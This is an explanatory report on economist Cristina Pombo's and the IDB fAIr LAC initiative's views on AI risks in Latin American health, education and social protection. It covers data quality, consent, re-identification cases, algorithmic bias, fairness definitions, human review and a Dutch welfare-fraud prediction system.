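# Cristina Pombo's views on AI risks in health, education and social protection in Latin America

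## Who Cristina Pombo is and how AI enters social services

Cristina Pombo is an economist who has advised the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), the regional bank that lends to and advises governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. Since about 2018 she has written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) in social services, meaning public services in health, education, social protection and employment. She favours using AI in these services but warns about how governments adopt it: which records the systems learn from, who agreed to their use, which groups get worse results, what happens to jobs, and whether a person checks the output before it affects someone's life.

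She wrote much of this with colleagues, and the bank issued some of it as policy, so separating her views from theirs and the bank's takes some care. Her job is the place to start.

### Pombo's posts

According to the undated profile *Cristina Pombo* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), she is Principal Advisor and Digital Lead in the IDB's Social Sector Department and "spearheads" fAIr LAC, the bank's initiative for responsible AI. She advises the department's manager and division chiefs on operations and on digital strategy in education, health, social protection, labour markets, gender, diversity and migration. She also belongs to the Network of Experts on AI at the OECD, whose 2019 AI principles fAIr LAC took as its guide. Before working on AI, she was a senior specialist in the bank's Office of External Relations, where she wrote about open innovation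 for the IDB's blog. Her background is in social policy, with later training in data ethics and digital government. She writes as an adviser to officials who buy and run AI systems, and her concerns reflect that role.

Pombo's last post on record appears to be Principal Advisor, but the sources all date from before 2026, so it is unclear whether she still holds it in December 2026. The speaker page for a 2021 talk in Trinidad and Tobago, Big Data Forum's *Cristina Pombo Rivera*, lists her as Principal Advisor and head of the Social Sector's "Digital and Data Cluster". An interviewer in Peru introduced her as a principal adviser in April 2023. In January 2025, the bank's framework on AI listed her as a contributor without giving a title.

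### What the bank can and cannot do

The IDB was founded in 1959. According to IDB (2023), it provides long-term finance for development, as well as research, policy advice, technical assistance and training. The IDB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists US$17.4 billion in approved loans, guarantees and grants for 2025, up from US$11.9 billion in 2024.

The bank cannot make law. *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (Cabrol, González and colleagues, 2020), the founding paper of fAIr LAC, with Pombo as one of its four authors, separates guides, voluntary checks and technical standards from the norms and laws that a government makes binding. The bank can write guides, help to draft standards and pay for experiments, but a parliament or ministry has to make the binding rules. For example, a recent IDB study covered by CaribMagPlus' *IDB* (2026) urged countries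 to design AI rules in proportion to what their institutions can handle, but no country has to follow it. Pombo's own calls for audits and human checks are also recommendations, and their force depends on the government that receives them.

### fAIr LAC from 2019 to 2025

The name Fair LAC joins "fair", "AI" and "LAC", the abbreviation for Latin America and the Caribbean. The initiative started with a small technical cooperation project. Early Warning System's *Fair LAC*, an entry in a public database of development-bank projects, lists it at US$0.53 million, with a voting date of 24 April 2019. The first stated aim was to build skills within the bank, starting with the Social Sector Department, so that staff could support the ethical use of AI in social services.

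Dutra-Borges de Almeida, writing for the telecommunications company Telefónica in *Telefónica joins the fAIr LAC initiative to promote the ethical use*, named the organisation C Minds as the initiative's main partner at launch, alongside Microsoft, Google, Telefónica and Canada's International Development Research Centre. Local partners included Uruguay's digital government agency AGESIC, Facebook and the Mexican university Tecnológico de Monterrey. Some of these companies sell the kind of technology the initiative was meant to keep in check. Cabrol and colleagues considered self-regulation by companies a useful first step, but conceded in general terms that a company's incentives can conflict with the public good.

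The 2020 paper divides the initiative's work into three lines:

- **Network.** An advisory group of experts from government, universities, business and civil society, plus a public observatory of AI projects in the region's social services.
- **Training.** Courses and guides for officials and entrepreneurs, together with pilot projects from which both they and the bank could learn.
- **Risk reduction.** Guidelines, self-assessments, technical standards and supervised trials of new rules, the last of these meant to inform national law.

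Local hubs were to adapt all this to each place. Cabrol and colleagues counted three by December 2019: the Mexican state of Jalisco, Uruguay and Costa Rica. Costa Rica's investment promotion agency, CINDE, described the Costa Rican hub as the fourth, after Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay. Cabrol and colleagues probably counted a hub that had not yet opened.

In November 2023 the bank and its innovation arm, IDB Lab, relaunched the initiative as fAIr LAC+ (Jamaica Observer, *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC*, 2023). The new version offered governments help with regulation, skills, and developing and adopting AI. It also added support for start-ups and a planned network of AI research centres. Its scope extended beyond social services and has kept growing. Vargas and Muente Kunigami (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group*,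 set out a plan to make fAIr LAC+ the coordinating body for AI across the bank group.

By November 2025, some of the work under the fAIr LAC name covered private firms. *fAIr Tech Radar* (Cruz, Mora and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 75 companies in nine countries for IDB Lab and gave them an average score of 2.9 for maturity in the responsible use of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey did not cover public hospitals, schools or benefit offices, and Pombo is not among its authors. A recent fAIr LAC publication is therefore weak evidence of what she thinks.

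### From school records to an official's decision

Most of the systems in this debate use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. School dropout is a good example because governments in the region care about it. Pombo (2020) wrote in *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America* that more than 22% of the region's students aged 18 to 24 drop out before finishing high school. The illustration that follows uses invented numbers and does not describe a working system.

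An education ministry wants to know which pupils are likely to leave school this year. Its staff collect records from earlier years showing each pupil's days absent, marks and repeated grades. They already know what happened to these pupils, so they mark each record 1 if the pupil left and 0 if the pupil stayed. Engineers call this outcome a label and the full set of records the training data. Learning from labelled records is called supervised learning.

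The software then looks for a formula that links the records to the labels. In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods that Cabrol and colleagues list, each item in the record gets a weight. The software adds up the weighted items into a score, *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Training is the search for the weights that best fit what happened to the earlier pupils. Suppose the search ends with

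*s* = −3 + 0.1 × (days absent) + 1.2 × (grades repeated).

A pupil with 15 absences and one repeated grade has a score of −0.3, which gives a dropout probability of about 43%. A pupil with three absences and no repeated grade has a score of −2.7, which gives a probability of about 6%. A neural network also fits a formula to old cases and applies it to new ones, but it has far more weights, and nobody can trace how it reached a result by reading the formula, as they can here.

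Before anyone relies on the formula, the staff should test it on former pupils whose records they held back from training. Testing it on the pupils used for training proves little. Cabrol and colleagues compare that mistake to giving an exam to a student who already has the answers.

Now the ministry runs the formula on this year's pupils and sends each district a ranked list. A district official with enough counsellors for 50 home visits decides whom to visit and what to offer. She could take the top 50 names, or she could ask the teachers first and learn that one pupil near the top missed three weeks with a broken leg, while another, well down the list, has just started working nights. The score doesn't include either fact. It also doesn't show what would help, since a pupil who cannot afford the bus needs something different from a pupil who is failing mathematics.

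A system like this, which gives an official a prediction, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person, is a decision-support system. The ministry could instead let the software act alone, for instance by sending the family a letter or opening a case file. The 2020 paper includes both arrangements in fAIr LAC's scope. They are very different for the pupil, because an official can catch a mistake only if the software doesn't act on it first.

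The training data can also be wrong. Suppose the school registry loses track of children whose families move to another municipality, and clerks record them as dropouts. The software can't tell a transfer from a dropout, so it will learn from the clerks' error and flag children whose families move for work.

### The conditions in the region

How often such errors occur depends on the state of a country's records and on who is there to notice them, so Pombo's argument depends partly on conditions in Latin America. In an interview with Gadgerss (2023), she attributed the region's lag in AI to low spending on research, too few trained specialists, unclear rules, and economic and social inequality, which she said could hold back adoption, especially in rural and marginalised areas.

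Cabrol and colleagues also started from inequality, describing the region as the most unequal in the world. More recent figures show uneven access to the technology. In data that Vargas and Muente Kunigami published in January 2025, 69.5% of households in Uruguay have a computer, compared with 83.1% in the United States. On the index behind those data, Uruguay scores 68.7 out of 100, the regional average is 29.2, and Honduras and El Salvador score below 14. Computer ownership is a rough proxy for income, but it bears directly on machine learning because people who seldom use digital services leave fewer records for a system to learn from.

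In 2020 Cabrol and colleagues wrote that countries in the region had digitised many social services, but in fragmented systems with little or no data on poor rural areas. Five years later Vargas and Muente Kunigami found that much of the region's information was still on paper. Of the 26 countries that borrow from the IDB, 17 had passed personal data protection laws, and only five had specific provisions on automated decisions. Some countries had never set up the authority that their law required.

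The framework estimates that 0.1% of the region's population has AI skills, against 0.32% worldwide. These figures come from LinkedIn, so they cover people who advertise their skills to employers and may say little about ministries. More tellingly, some data protection authorities lack enough technical staff to deal with AI at all. The trade magazine Intelligent CIO LATAM, summarising the 2025 Latin American AI Index, described adoption as concentrated in a few countries and focused mainly on ready-made products. A ministry that buys a ready-made product still needs staff who can ask whose records were used to build it, and whether those people resemble the people it will be used to assess.

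All these measure the region's readiness for AI. They make Pombo's worries plausible, but they don't include counts of people harmed by AI systems, so they can't show how often those worries come true.

There is strong pressure to adopt AI, notably from the IDB. Chaparro Rincón (2026), in *La adopción plena de la inteligencia artificial puede elevar un 5,1 %*, reported an IDB estimate that efficient adoption of AI could raise the region's output by 5.1% over ten years. An earlier IDB analysis, reported in ABC Color's *La productividad regional cayó 0,4% anual* (2026), made the gains depend on closing gaps in skills, digital infrastructure, investment and institutional capacity. These gaps, which are similar to those Pombo listed in 2023, appear in the analysis as obstacles to growth. In her work they are also a source of risk to the people who receive social services.

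### Which texts are Pombo's own

Pombo is the sole author or speaker in only two substantial texts. The first is her post of 3 June 2020 for the OECD's AI site. Its disclaimer separates her opinions from those of the OECD but not from those of the IDB, and most of the post presents the bank's initiative. The second is the *Gadgerss* interview of 13 April 2023, which she gave around the time of a conference talk in Peru on the risks of data and AI in social services. She answers questions about risk at some length in the interview, which makes it the best single guide to her own position.

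Attributing views to Pombo from her co-authored work requires more caution. That work begins with 2019 publications on data, including *El ABC de la interoperabilidad de los servicios sociales*, a guide to connecting the records of different social services, which lists Pombo first of five authors. The 2020 paper has four authors, listed alphabetically on its title page but with Pombo first in the catalogue entry, IDB (2020), and neither order shows who wrote which passage. She put her name to the paper's arguments, but it would be unfair to quote a sentence from it as hers.

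Pombo's connection to the 2025 framework is weaker still. Vargas and Muente Kunigami led it and are the only people credited in the bank's catalogue, while the document names Pombo as one of 25 other contributors. The framework also discloses that its authors edited the text with three commercial chatbots, so its wording doesn't show what any one contributor thinks.

| Date | Text or talk | Authorship | As evidence of Pombo's view |
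|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *El ABC de la interoperabilidad de los servicios sociales* | Pombo and four co-authors | Shared position |
| January 2020 | Founding paper of fAIr LAC, Cabrol and colleagues | Four authors, including Pombo | Shared position |
| 3 June 2020 | Post for the OECD's AI site, Pombo | Pombo alone | Her own, in her role at the bank |
| 2021 | "The road to AI for social Good", talk at the Big Data Forum | Pombo alone | Speaker page has a title and biography only |
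| 13 April 2023 | Interview with Gadgerss | Pombo's answers | Her own, and the most direct |
| January 2025 | AI framework, Vargas and Muente Kunigami | Two lead authors; Pombo a contributor | The bank group's strategy |
| Undated | Posts on AI risks, personal data and automating social services, IDB blog | Listed on Pombo's page, which does not name co-authors | Probably her own |

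## Data quality, privacy and consent, 2018 to 2019

Pombo's warnings about AI started with data. Pombo, Gupta and Stankovich (2018), in *Social Services for Digital Citizens*, looked at emerging technologies that could change social services in the region. The three then drew on the book for an undated post on the Spanish-language blog of the BID, to use the bank's Spanish initials. Ravi Gupta is an innovation strategist, and Mirjana Stankovic (the post's spelling) is a lawyer and economist. They are enthusiastic about AI in the post, especially open-source tools, but they ask anyone building a social service with it to consider four things:

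1. Predicting a problem is different from knowing its cause.
2. A system needs a large amount of good data to learn from.
3. Someone has to check the quality of the data and whom they represent.
4. The system needs a full cybersecurity plan.

Pombo and her co-authors say least about the last of these. They want public bodies to coordinate their defences against hackers and to design privacy into their systems from the start. They add that a tool can be secure without being closed.

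### Darkness and poverty

Their example for the first point comes from Stanford University's Sustainability and AI Lab, where researchers used satellite images to predict which areas are poor. One useful predictor was the absence of light at night. Pombo, Gupta and Stankovic point out that darkness doesn't cause poverty, but the two tend to occur together, so including darkness in a model improves its predictions.

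In a hypothetical country, 80 of 100 dark villages are poor, compared with 20 of 100 lit villages. A ministry that can afford to visit only 100 villages should choose the dark ones, because it will find four times as many poor villages among them. It can make this choice without knowing why those villages are dark.

Suppose the ministry puts street lamps in every dark village. The next satellite images show 200 lit villages, and the model predicts that only 20 in every 100 are poor, although nobody's income has changed. The model had estimated P(poor | lit), the share of already lit villages that are poor. The ministry needed P(poor | do(lit)), the share that would be poor after someone lit them, which can't be learned from more images of the same kind.

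The lamps are an easy case. Darkness can also mean that a village has no electricity, which may well keep it poor, and the images also can't show whether it does. The ministry could find out by connecting some villages before others, choosing them by lot, and comparing incomes later. The paper doesn't cover methods, only the general point that some policy problems require a better understanding of causes. This is standard statistics, but it is worth repeating to an official who has just seen an accurate poverty map and has to decide what to spend money on.

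### People missing from the records

Pombo and her co-authors criticize the quality of government data, which they say is fragmented and lacks common standards. They want training data to be a representative sample of the population, and they ask how many people have the internet access or smartphone needed to use a digital service or appear in its data. The post doesn't mention rural areas, which come up in fAIr LAC's founding paper in 2020 and again in Pombo's 2023 interview.

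People can drop out of the data at several stages. A family without internet access leaves no record in an online service. It may have records at the clinic and the school, but if one clerk misspelled the surname and the other left out the identity number, nobody can link the two files, and each looks incomplete. Engineers often discard incomplete records before training a model, and the running system may be unable to score a family whose record is incomplete.

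Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 families qualify for a benefit, 600 in town and 400 in villages. Complete records exist for 540 of the town families and 160 of the village families. Village families make up 40% of those who qualify but only 23% of the training data, which can bias the results against them. If the ministry pays only families with a score, the 240 village families and 60 town families without complete records get nothing, even if the scores are accurate for everyone else.

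Pombo, Gupta and Stankovic recommend checking the demographics of the people who use an AI-supported service. In this example, the check works only if the ministry already knows that 40% of eligible families live in villages. It would need a census or household survey to know this, because the service's own records leave out the families who don't use it.

Pombo later helped to measure part of this problem in *¿(Des)conectados?* (Pombo, Roseth and colleagues, 2025), which used some 23,000 survey responses from 11 countries to study how people deal with government offices. Only 14% had completed their latest transaction entirely online, while 48% had done so in person. The online share was 29% among people with a university education and 7% among those with primary schooling or less. Rural residents, Indigenous people, Afro-descendants and people with disabilities also lagged. IDB's *When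 Government Goes Digital, Who Gets Left Behind?* (2026), which draws on that book, reports that 74% of university-educated people have a computer at home, compared with 15% of people with only primary education.

These figures are about who uses online services, which isn't quite the same as whose records train AI systems. A visit in person also leaves a digital record if a clerk types it in. Still, they make it likely that a system trained on online transactions would see too little of poor and rural families. (The book also gives a later job for Pombo than the OECD profile does: senior operations adviser to the bank's president. It describes her coordination of the Social Sector's digital and AI work as a previous role.)

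### Consent for a stated purpose

Filling these gaps means collecting more data about people, who may object. *La gestión ética de los datos* (Buenadicha, Galdon Clavell and colleagues, 2019) sets out terms on which public bodies could collect it. Pombo is the last of its five authors, who are listed alphabetically. A disclaimer separates their opinions from the bank's.

Their model is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. An agency should decide what it wants the data for, tell the people concerned and obtain their consent. If the purpose changes, it should ask again. Under the GDPR principles they cite, it should also collect only the data the purpose requires and keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Personal data include names and other information that can lead to a person, such as a phone's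 identifier, a location or a fingerprint.

The rule on new purposes is the most demanding. Schools record attendance for administration, so using those records to predict who will drop out, as in the earlier example, is a new purpose. On this argument, a ministry that wants to do so has to ask the families for consent. Governments often train models on records they collected for other reasons, so a strict reading of the rule would affect many projects.

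Buenadicha and colleagues allow exceptions. Public bodies have other legal grounds for holding some data, and it would be irresponsible to let people delete their tax records. But for predictive models, and for policies with a large effect on fundamental rights, they treat consent as central to a new "social contract". By this they mean a political understanding in which governments may use personal data on a large scale to improve social services, and citizens can trust them to do so responsibly.

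Pombo expressed a similar concern in *Data and privacy*, an undated IDB article presenting the report. "Citizens do not really know the implications of giving their data," she said. This creates a difficulty for the report, since people can't meaningfully consent to giving their data if they don't know the implications. She did not object to personalised services, but she opposed collecting data for its own sake.

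### What agencies should ask

The authors turn their principles into criteria for public bodies. BID's *La importancia de conocer e implementar las buenas prácticas*, a blog post about the report, reduces them to four groups of questions:

- What will the agency use the data for, and how will people benefit?
- Who will benefit, who could suffer, and what inequalities could result?
- Which data are available, which would be desirable, and what biases do they contain?
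- Are any of the data personal or sensitive?

The full report recommends that an agency do more work before starting a project. The agency should first measure how well its present system performs, so that it can later tell whether the data helped. For example, a network of community health centres in Chicago found that it was giving early screening tests to only 53% of the patients who went on to develop type 2 diabetes. This identified a specific problem and a specific action, a blood test, that a prediction could trigger. The agency should then try the new system on a small scale and, if possible, pay for an independent evaluation.

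Buenadicha and colleagues also say that a project is ethical only if its benefits exceed its costs. They don't explain how to weigh a loss of privacy against, say, earlier treatment for diabetes, so two agencies could answer every question honestly and reach opposite decisions.

### Re-identification

Agencies often promise to remove names before they share data. This protects people less than it seems to, because someone can still work out who a record belongs to, usually by combining it with other information. This is called re-identification. Suppose a hospital publishes a list of operations, without names, in a town of 10,000 people. A neighbour knows that a woman in her forties had a hip replacement in March. About 5,000 people in the town are women, perhaps 700 of them are in their forties, and only one had that operation that month, so the neighbour can find her entry and read the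 rest of her record.

A similar case in the report comes from Australia. In 2016 a medical programme and a pharmaceutical programme published patient records that were supposed to be anonymous. Researchers at the University of Melbourne found they could identify patients by matching the unencrypted parts of the records with known facts about them, such as their sex or the procedures they had undergone.

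Genetic data are even harder to anonymize. The report's other medical case is the 1000 Genomes Project, a research database of DNA without names, in which Gymrek and colleagues re-identified 50 people in 2013. The Y chromosome passes from father to son, as surnames often do, so the researchers could infer a likely surname by comparing Y-chromosome markers with data on public genealogy websites. They then narrowed the search by age and place.

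For this reason Buenadicha and colleagues distinguish anonymisation, which makes it impossible to link a record to a person, from pseudonymisation, which replaces the name with a code that someone with additional information can reverse. They suggest that an agency could ask a specialist to try to re-identify people in its data before publishing it. In the two medical cases, researchers re-identified people to expose the weakness, so the cases show that re-identification is possible, but not that it harmed anyone.

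The report also covers a security failure at Chile's health ministry, which the investigative outlet CIPER revealed in 2016. About 100,000 officials and outside contractors could open files with the names, addresses and treatments of people who had a mental illness or HIV, or who had asked for the morning-after pill. About three million files were exposed for months.

### inBloom

The report's main example from education is inBloom, which offered American schools cloud storage for all their data on pupils. Many school districts signed up. Parents then asked whether their children's records could reach outsiders and affect their future, and who could see information about learning difficulties or family problems. They also asked whether inBloom would keep the data forever and what decisions were being made from the children's behaviour online.

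inBloom closed in 2014. Buenadicha and colleagues call it a start-up that went bankrupt, which is not quite right: it was a non-profit organisation, and the Education Week article they cite reported a decision to shut down. Their account doesn't include a leak or a misused record. It is better evidence about trust than about harm, because parents' worries were enough to end the project. It also supports the authors' advice to involve the people affected from the beginning, before a system already holds their children's files.

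### Two problems with the argument

Consent means little if people lose too much by refusing it. A mother applying for a cash transfer may find a box on the form allowing the ministry to use her data in a predictive model. If she would lose the money by leaving it blank, her tick shows that she needs the money. Buenadicha and colleagues don't discuss this case, although it is common in social services. They also overstate how central consent is to European law. It is one of six legal grounds for using data under the GDPR, and according to recital 43 of the regulation's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free when a public authority asks for it.

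If the ministry promises that refusal won't affect the benefit, the people who refuse will drop out of the training data. The data will then become less representative if distrust of government is highest in the groups that are already missing. The report's other safeguards work better here because they don't depend on the applicant's choice. They are limits on what data can be collected and for what purpose, a simple way to correct errors without going to court, and independent evaluation.

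The other problem is that representing excluded groups usually requires collecting more information about them. The standards the authors summarise include a United Nations rule against recording people's racial or ethnic origin. A ministry that followed it strictly could not check whether Indigenous children were missing from its records. The authors don't comment on this conflict.

Being included in the data can also be a burden. In the Argentine province of Salta, a model for predicting teenage pregnancy flagged 397 girls from poorer neighbourhoods as high-risk. A minister said the results had gone to the relevant government departments, but didn't explain how the girls would be told. Civil society groups warned of stigma and a loss of privacy.

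Pombo and her co-authors recommend that agencies plan for this by working out which data they need, looking for gaps and biases, considering the effects on vulnerable groups, and protecting whatever they collect. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between representation and privacy. Members of a small community are easier to re-identify than residents of a large city, so the groups with the most to gain from better representation also face a higher risk of being identified. A sample survey can help because it lets a ministry estimate who is missing without adding everyone's ethnicity to a permanent file.

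### Data protection law in 2026

All of these safeguards need a law and someone to enforce it. The bank's 2025 framework showed that some countries in the region lack one or the other. Putting both in place can take a long time, as it did in Chile.

Chile's new data protection law, number 21.719, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, with a new agency to enforce it. In *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, Marusic (2026) reported in August that the agency had missed its 1 June deadline and that large business associations wanted a postponement. The government proposed a one-year delay. In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), Marcelo Drago, who heads an association of data protection professionals, blamed the state's lack of preparation and said the delay should be six months at most. He argued that a longer delay would reward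 organisations that had not prepared.

The bill gives both public bodies and companies more time but does not change the law's substantive obligations, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). On 18 November, 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported that Congress had settled on 15 October 2027 as the new date. The next day, El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the bill as ready to become law and reported that it includes a provision for appointing the agency's council early.

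Chile's new law is therefore not in force in December 2026 if the government published the postponement before the original start date of 1 December. The November coverage doesn't confirm that it did. In either case, the agency meant to enforce the law was still not in place in mid-November.

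## Bias, exclusion and human review, 2019 to 2020

A data protection law limits which records a government can use, but an agency can obey it and still run a system that treats people unfairly. Cabrol and colleagues address this problem in fAIr LAC's founding paper, distinguishing errors in a system's recommendations from the burden on people when an agency uses it.

They use "algorithmic bias" to mean systematic errors that produce unfair results for a group or a person. Unequal impact means that using a system burdens one group more than others, and it can happen even when the recommendations are unbiased. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to choose families for an interview, and the software wrongly selects 5% of the honest families in every group. A street vendor called to a weekday interview loses a day's income, while a salaried clerk loses none. Evening interviews might fix this,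 but better training data won't.

Cabrol and colleagues give the example of scores that predict whether an offender will reoffend, which can meet a chosen standard of fairness and still do cumulative damage to certain groups and keep them marginalised. One American score, COMPAS, also seems to have had biased errors. Buenadicha and colleagues cite an investigation by the news outlet ProPublica that found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating.

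### How data cause bias

Cabrol and colleagues trace bias in training data to past discrimination and to a shortage of examples from some groups. Discrimination enters the data through the labels, which often record decisions by officials or managers. For instance, a hiring system trained on decisions from a male-dominated industry learns to favor men.

The same thing can happen in social services. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 benefit recipients, 5% of whom break the rules. Inspectors distrust the first district, so they check 400 people there and find 20 violations, but check only 100 in the second and find five. If engineers label everyone else as honest, the training data will show four times as much fraud in the first district, and the software will send the inspectors back there. If the inspectors had chosen people at random and the engineers had used only the checked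 files, the rate would have been 5% in both.

A shortage of examples causes a different problem. A model can be accurate for the population as a whole and inaccurate for a small group from which it has learned little. Suppose 90% of a service's users face an error rate of 2%, and the other 10% face a rate of 20%. The overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

Among 10,000 users, the software makes 180 errors for the 9,000 people in the majority and 200 for the 1,000 in the minority, so one tenth of the users suffer more than half of the errors. A minister who hears only the overall error rate of 3.8% will probably be pleased and won't learn of this disparity.

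The paper mentions resampling as a remedy. Engineers can use fewer records from the large group or repeat records from the small one, to give the small group more weight in training. This can help, but repeating the files of 50 village families adds no information about how other village families live. The agency may still have to collect more data, which raises problems of consent and privacy.

### Two definitions of fairness

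Even with good data, an agency has to decide what a fair result would be. Cabrol and colleagues list several definitions, two of which can conflict. Demographic parity requires each group to receive a benefit at the same rate, while equality of opportunity requires people with the same qualifications to have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group.

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for 60 scholarships, which only qualified applicants can win. Group A has 60 qualified applicants, and group B has 30.

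| Rule | Awards to A | Awards to B | Chance for a qualified applicant in A | Chance for a qualified applicant in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 30 | 30 | 50% | 100% |
| Equality of opportunity | 40 | 20 | 67% | 67% |

If both groups receive awards at the same rate, every qualified applicant in B gets a scholarship and half of those in A miss out. Applicants from A win twice as many awards as those from B if all qualified applicants have the same chance. Better software cannot satisfy both rules here, because a group's award rate is its share of qualified applicants multiplied by the chance that a qualified applicant wins. If the shares differ, either the rates or the chances must differ too.

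The choice depends largely on why B has fewer qualified applicants. If "qualified" means reaching a certain exam mark, and B's schools had no mathematics teacher, giving qualified applicants equal chances will mean that a smaller share of B's applicants win scholarships because their schools failed them. But if students can't follow the course without the mathematics, equal award rates may not help them.

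Cabrol and colleagues accept that the definition of bias can vary between countries and cultures, and that a society may want to favour a group temporarily to make up for past discrimination. They call for open debate because engineers can't reduce bias until someone has defined it. They don't say who should decide if the debate ends in disagreement.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined a Dutch city's model for selecting welfare cases to investigate. The city had tested whether the model worked equally well for men and women, and for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens. Here too, the model could count as fair or unfair depending on the measure of performance.

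Removing group membership from the data doesn't avoid the choice. Cabrol and colleagues mention this approach, "fairness through unawareness", in a footnote and object that it leaves no way to evaluate the result. The software may also pick up the same pattern from an address or the number of children in a family.

### Facial recognition and Kalluri's objection

The paper illustrates the shortage of examples with Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of face-analysis software. The error rate was 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. The paper calls this facial recognition, but the products in the study guessed people's gender and didn't identify anyone. The figures are also too old to describe software on sale in 2026.

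More recent tests show that the gap persisted in systems in use. In December 2025 the British government released tests by the National Physical Laboratory of software that police used to search a national database for faces. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database wrongly produced a possible match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. The government said it had bought a replacement that could run without significant differences between groups. The gap is therefore probably avoidable.

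A July 2020 post on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, apparently by Pombo, begins with a Google advertisement in which a Black woman unlocks a phone with her face in a dark room. The post welcomes the improvement and argues that it was needed because engineers had left Black women out of the training data. According to the post, the engineers didn't think to include them because few Black women were part of their world.

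Companies could now fill the gap by scanning more Black faces, an idea the author finds somewhat dystopian. She doesn't oppose it, since she wants the technology to include everyone, but she thinks companies should be clear about what they collect, how, with what consent and at what price, much as researchers are when they run a scientific survey. She has in mind a history that includes slavery, mass incarceration and medical experiments on minorities.

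She writes that two weeks earlier she would have ended there, with a call to use facial recognition ethically. Then Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, published a column in *Nature* arguing that people should stop asking whether AI is good or fair and ask how it shifts power. This is a serious objection to solving bias with better data. A face-search system that works equally well for everyone is more useful than a biased one to a police force that watches mainly Black neighbourhoods. Fixing the errors could make residents easier to follow without giving them any say in who watches them.

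Assuming the post is hers, Pombo accepts part of this. She passes on Kalluri's demand that the people AI is most likely to harm take part in its design: women, Afro-descendants, Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and people on low incomes. She recommends the column and asks readers how to apply its approach in Latin America. But she doesn't give up the idea of ethical technology or propose letting these groups stop a project. Being able to comment on a design but not reject it would give them some influence but little power. Going further would be awkward for the IDB, whose clients are governments.

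### The case for AI as support only

Cabrol and colleagues ask whether an agency should build an AI system at all. For each proposed use, they want the agency to analyze need and proportionality by considering the risk to people's rights, how many people the system could affect and how vulnerable they are. This follows from their warning against "technological solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that technology can solve social problems by itself. They say AI will be of little use or unsuitable for some problems.

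They also warn against choosing a technology first and then looking for a problem to solve with it. Even a necessary system that works can do harm if the agency responds to its output with the wrong policy. The test gives officials a reason to say no, which is valuable when they are dealing with a vendor. But it doesn't set a threshold, so a determined minister could probably justify most projects under it.

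Cabrol and colleagues imagine an algorithm that decides the order in which an emergency department sees its patients, and a patient who dies because help came too late. They ask whether the hospital, the doctor on duty or the company that rents out the software would be responsible. They leave the question open and call for rules on liability, money for compensation and a way for people to challenge a result.

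Buenadicha and colleagues had argued a year earlier that algorithms can inform a decision, but responsibility should lie with people and institutions, because all algorithms produce false positives and false negatives. In the emergency department, this gives the family someone to hold to account, but it doesn't make the death less likely if the nurse has a minute per patient and can't see why the software ranked one of them last. A reviewer needs the time, information and authority to disagree with the software.

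The 2020 paper takes some evidence on how officials behave from a 2019 report by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, based on a literature review, interviews with public servants and discussions with experts. Some users ignored the software's advice altogether. Others combined it with their own expertise and common sense, which reintroduced their biases. The paper also cites research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who see both an algorithm and a person make mistakes lose confidence in the algorithm faster, even when it has done better than the person.

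Cabrol and colleagues conclude from this, and from the limits of AI where the stakes are high, that one "could suggest" using AI only as support. They are right to be tentative, because the evidence partly counts against this conclusion. If officials ignore good advice or follow it only when it suits their prejudices, leaving the decision to them preserves the bias that the software might have reduced. The better argument for human review is that a person can notice a fact missing from the data, such as the pupil's broken leg in the earlier example. Nesta's three principles for making AI work as support were context, understanding and agency.

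### The Dutch benefit-fraud system

In the Netherlands, software used past records to estimate who might be claiming benefits fraudulently, but staff decided whether to open an investigation or stop a payment. Buenadicha and colleagues had presented this as an example of human review that combined data with human judgement, while raising doubts about consent, profiling and old prejudices in the data.

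The report's source is an April 2018 article by Hijink in the newspaper NRC about software used by a handful of local authorities. This software was not SyRI, the better-known national system that linked records from many agencies and that a court in The Hague stopped in February 2020. DutchNews' *Dutch councils use algorithms to identify potential social security fraudsters* (2018) summarises Hijink's article, names Lekstroom and parts of Zeeland, and mentions a council in Zuid-Holland that wanted to stay anonymous. De Ingenieur's *Algorithm predicts welfare fraud* describes what is almost certainly the same software and names Totta Data Lab as the developer.

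Human review was required, at least on paper. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Raemakers en Verhoeven* (2018), a record of parliamentary questions and answers, the Dutch government said that officials had to investigate every signal and hear the person's side before imposing a penalty. According to DutchNews, half of 100 people the software identified turned out to be cheating. De Ingenieur gives a range of two to five in every ten. By either figure, investigators cleared at least half of those identified, and without this review many people could have lost their benefits because of the software's mistakes.

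But this doesn't show how much fraud the software missed or whether the investigators were right each time. The people they cleared had still gone through an investigation.

The fullest account comes from Nissewaard, a municipality in Zuid-Holland that worked with Totta and may have been the anonymous council. According to its own privacy assessment, *DPIA Data analyse opsporing misbruik en fraude Participatiewet* (Buis, Schipper and Slavenburg, 2020), the municipality had about 2,300 welfare recipients. Staff used to recheck 90% of them every year, but with the software they rechecked 40 people. The improper payments they found rose from €60,000 to €75,000, while the time they spent fell from 6,210 hours to 120.

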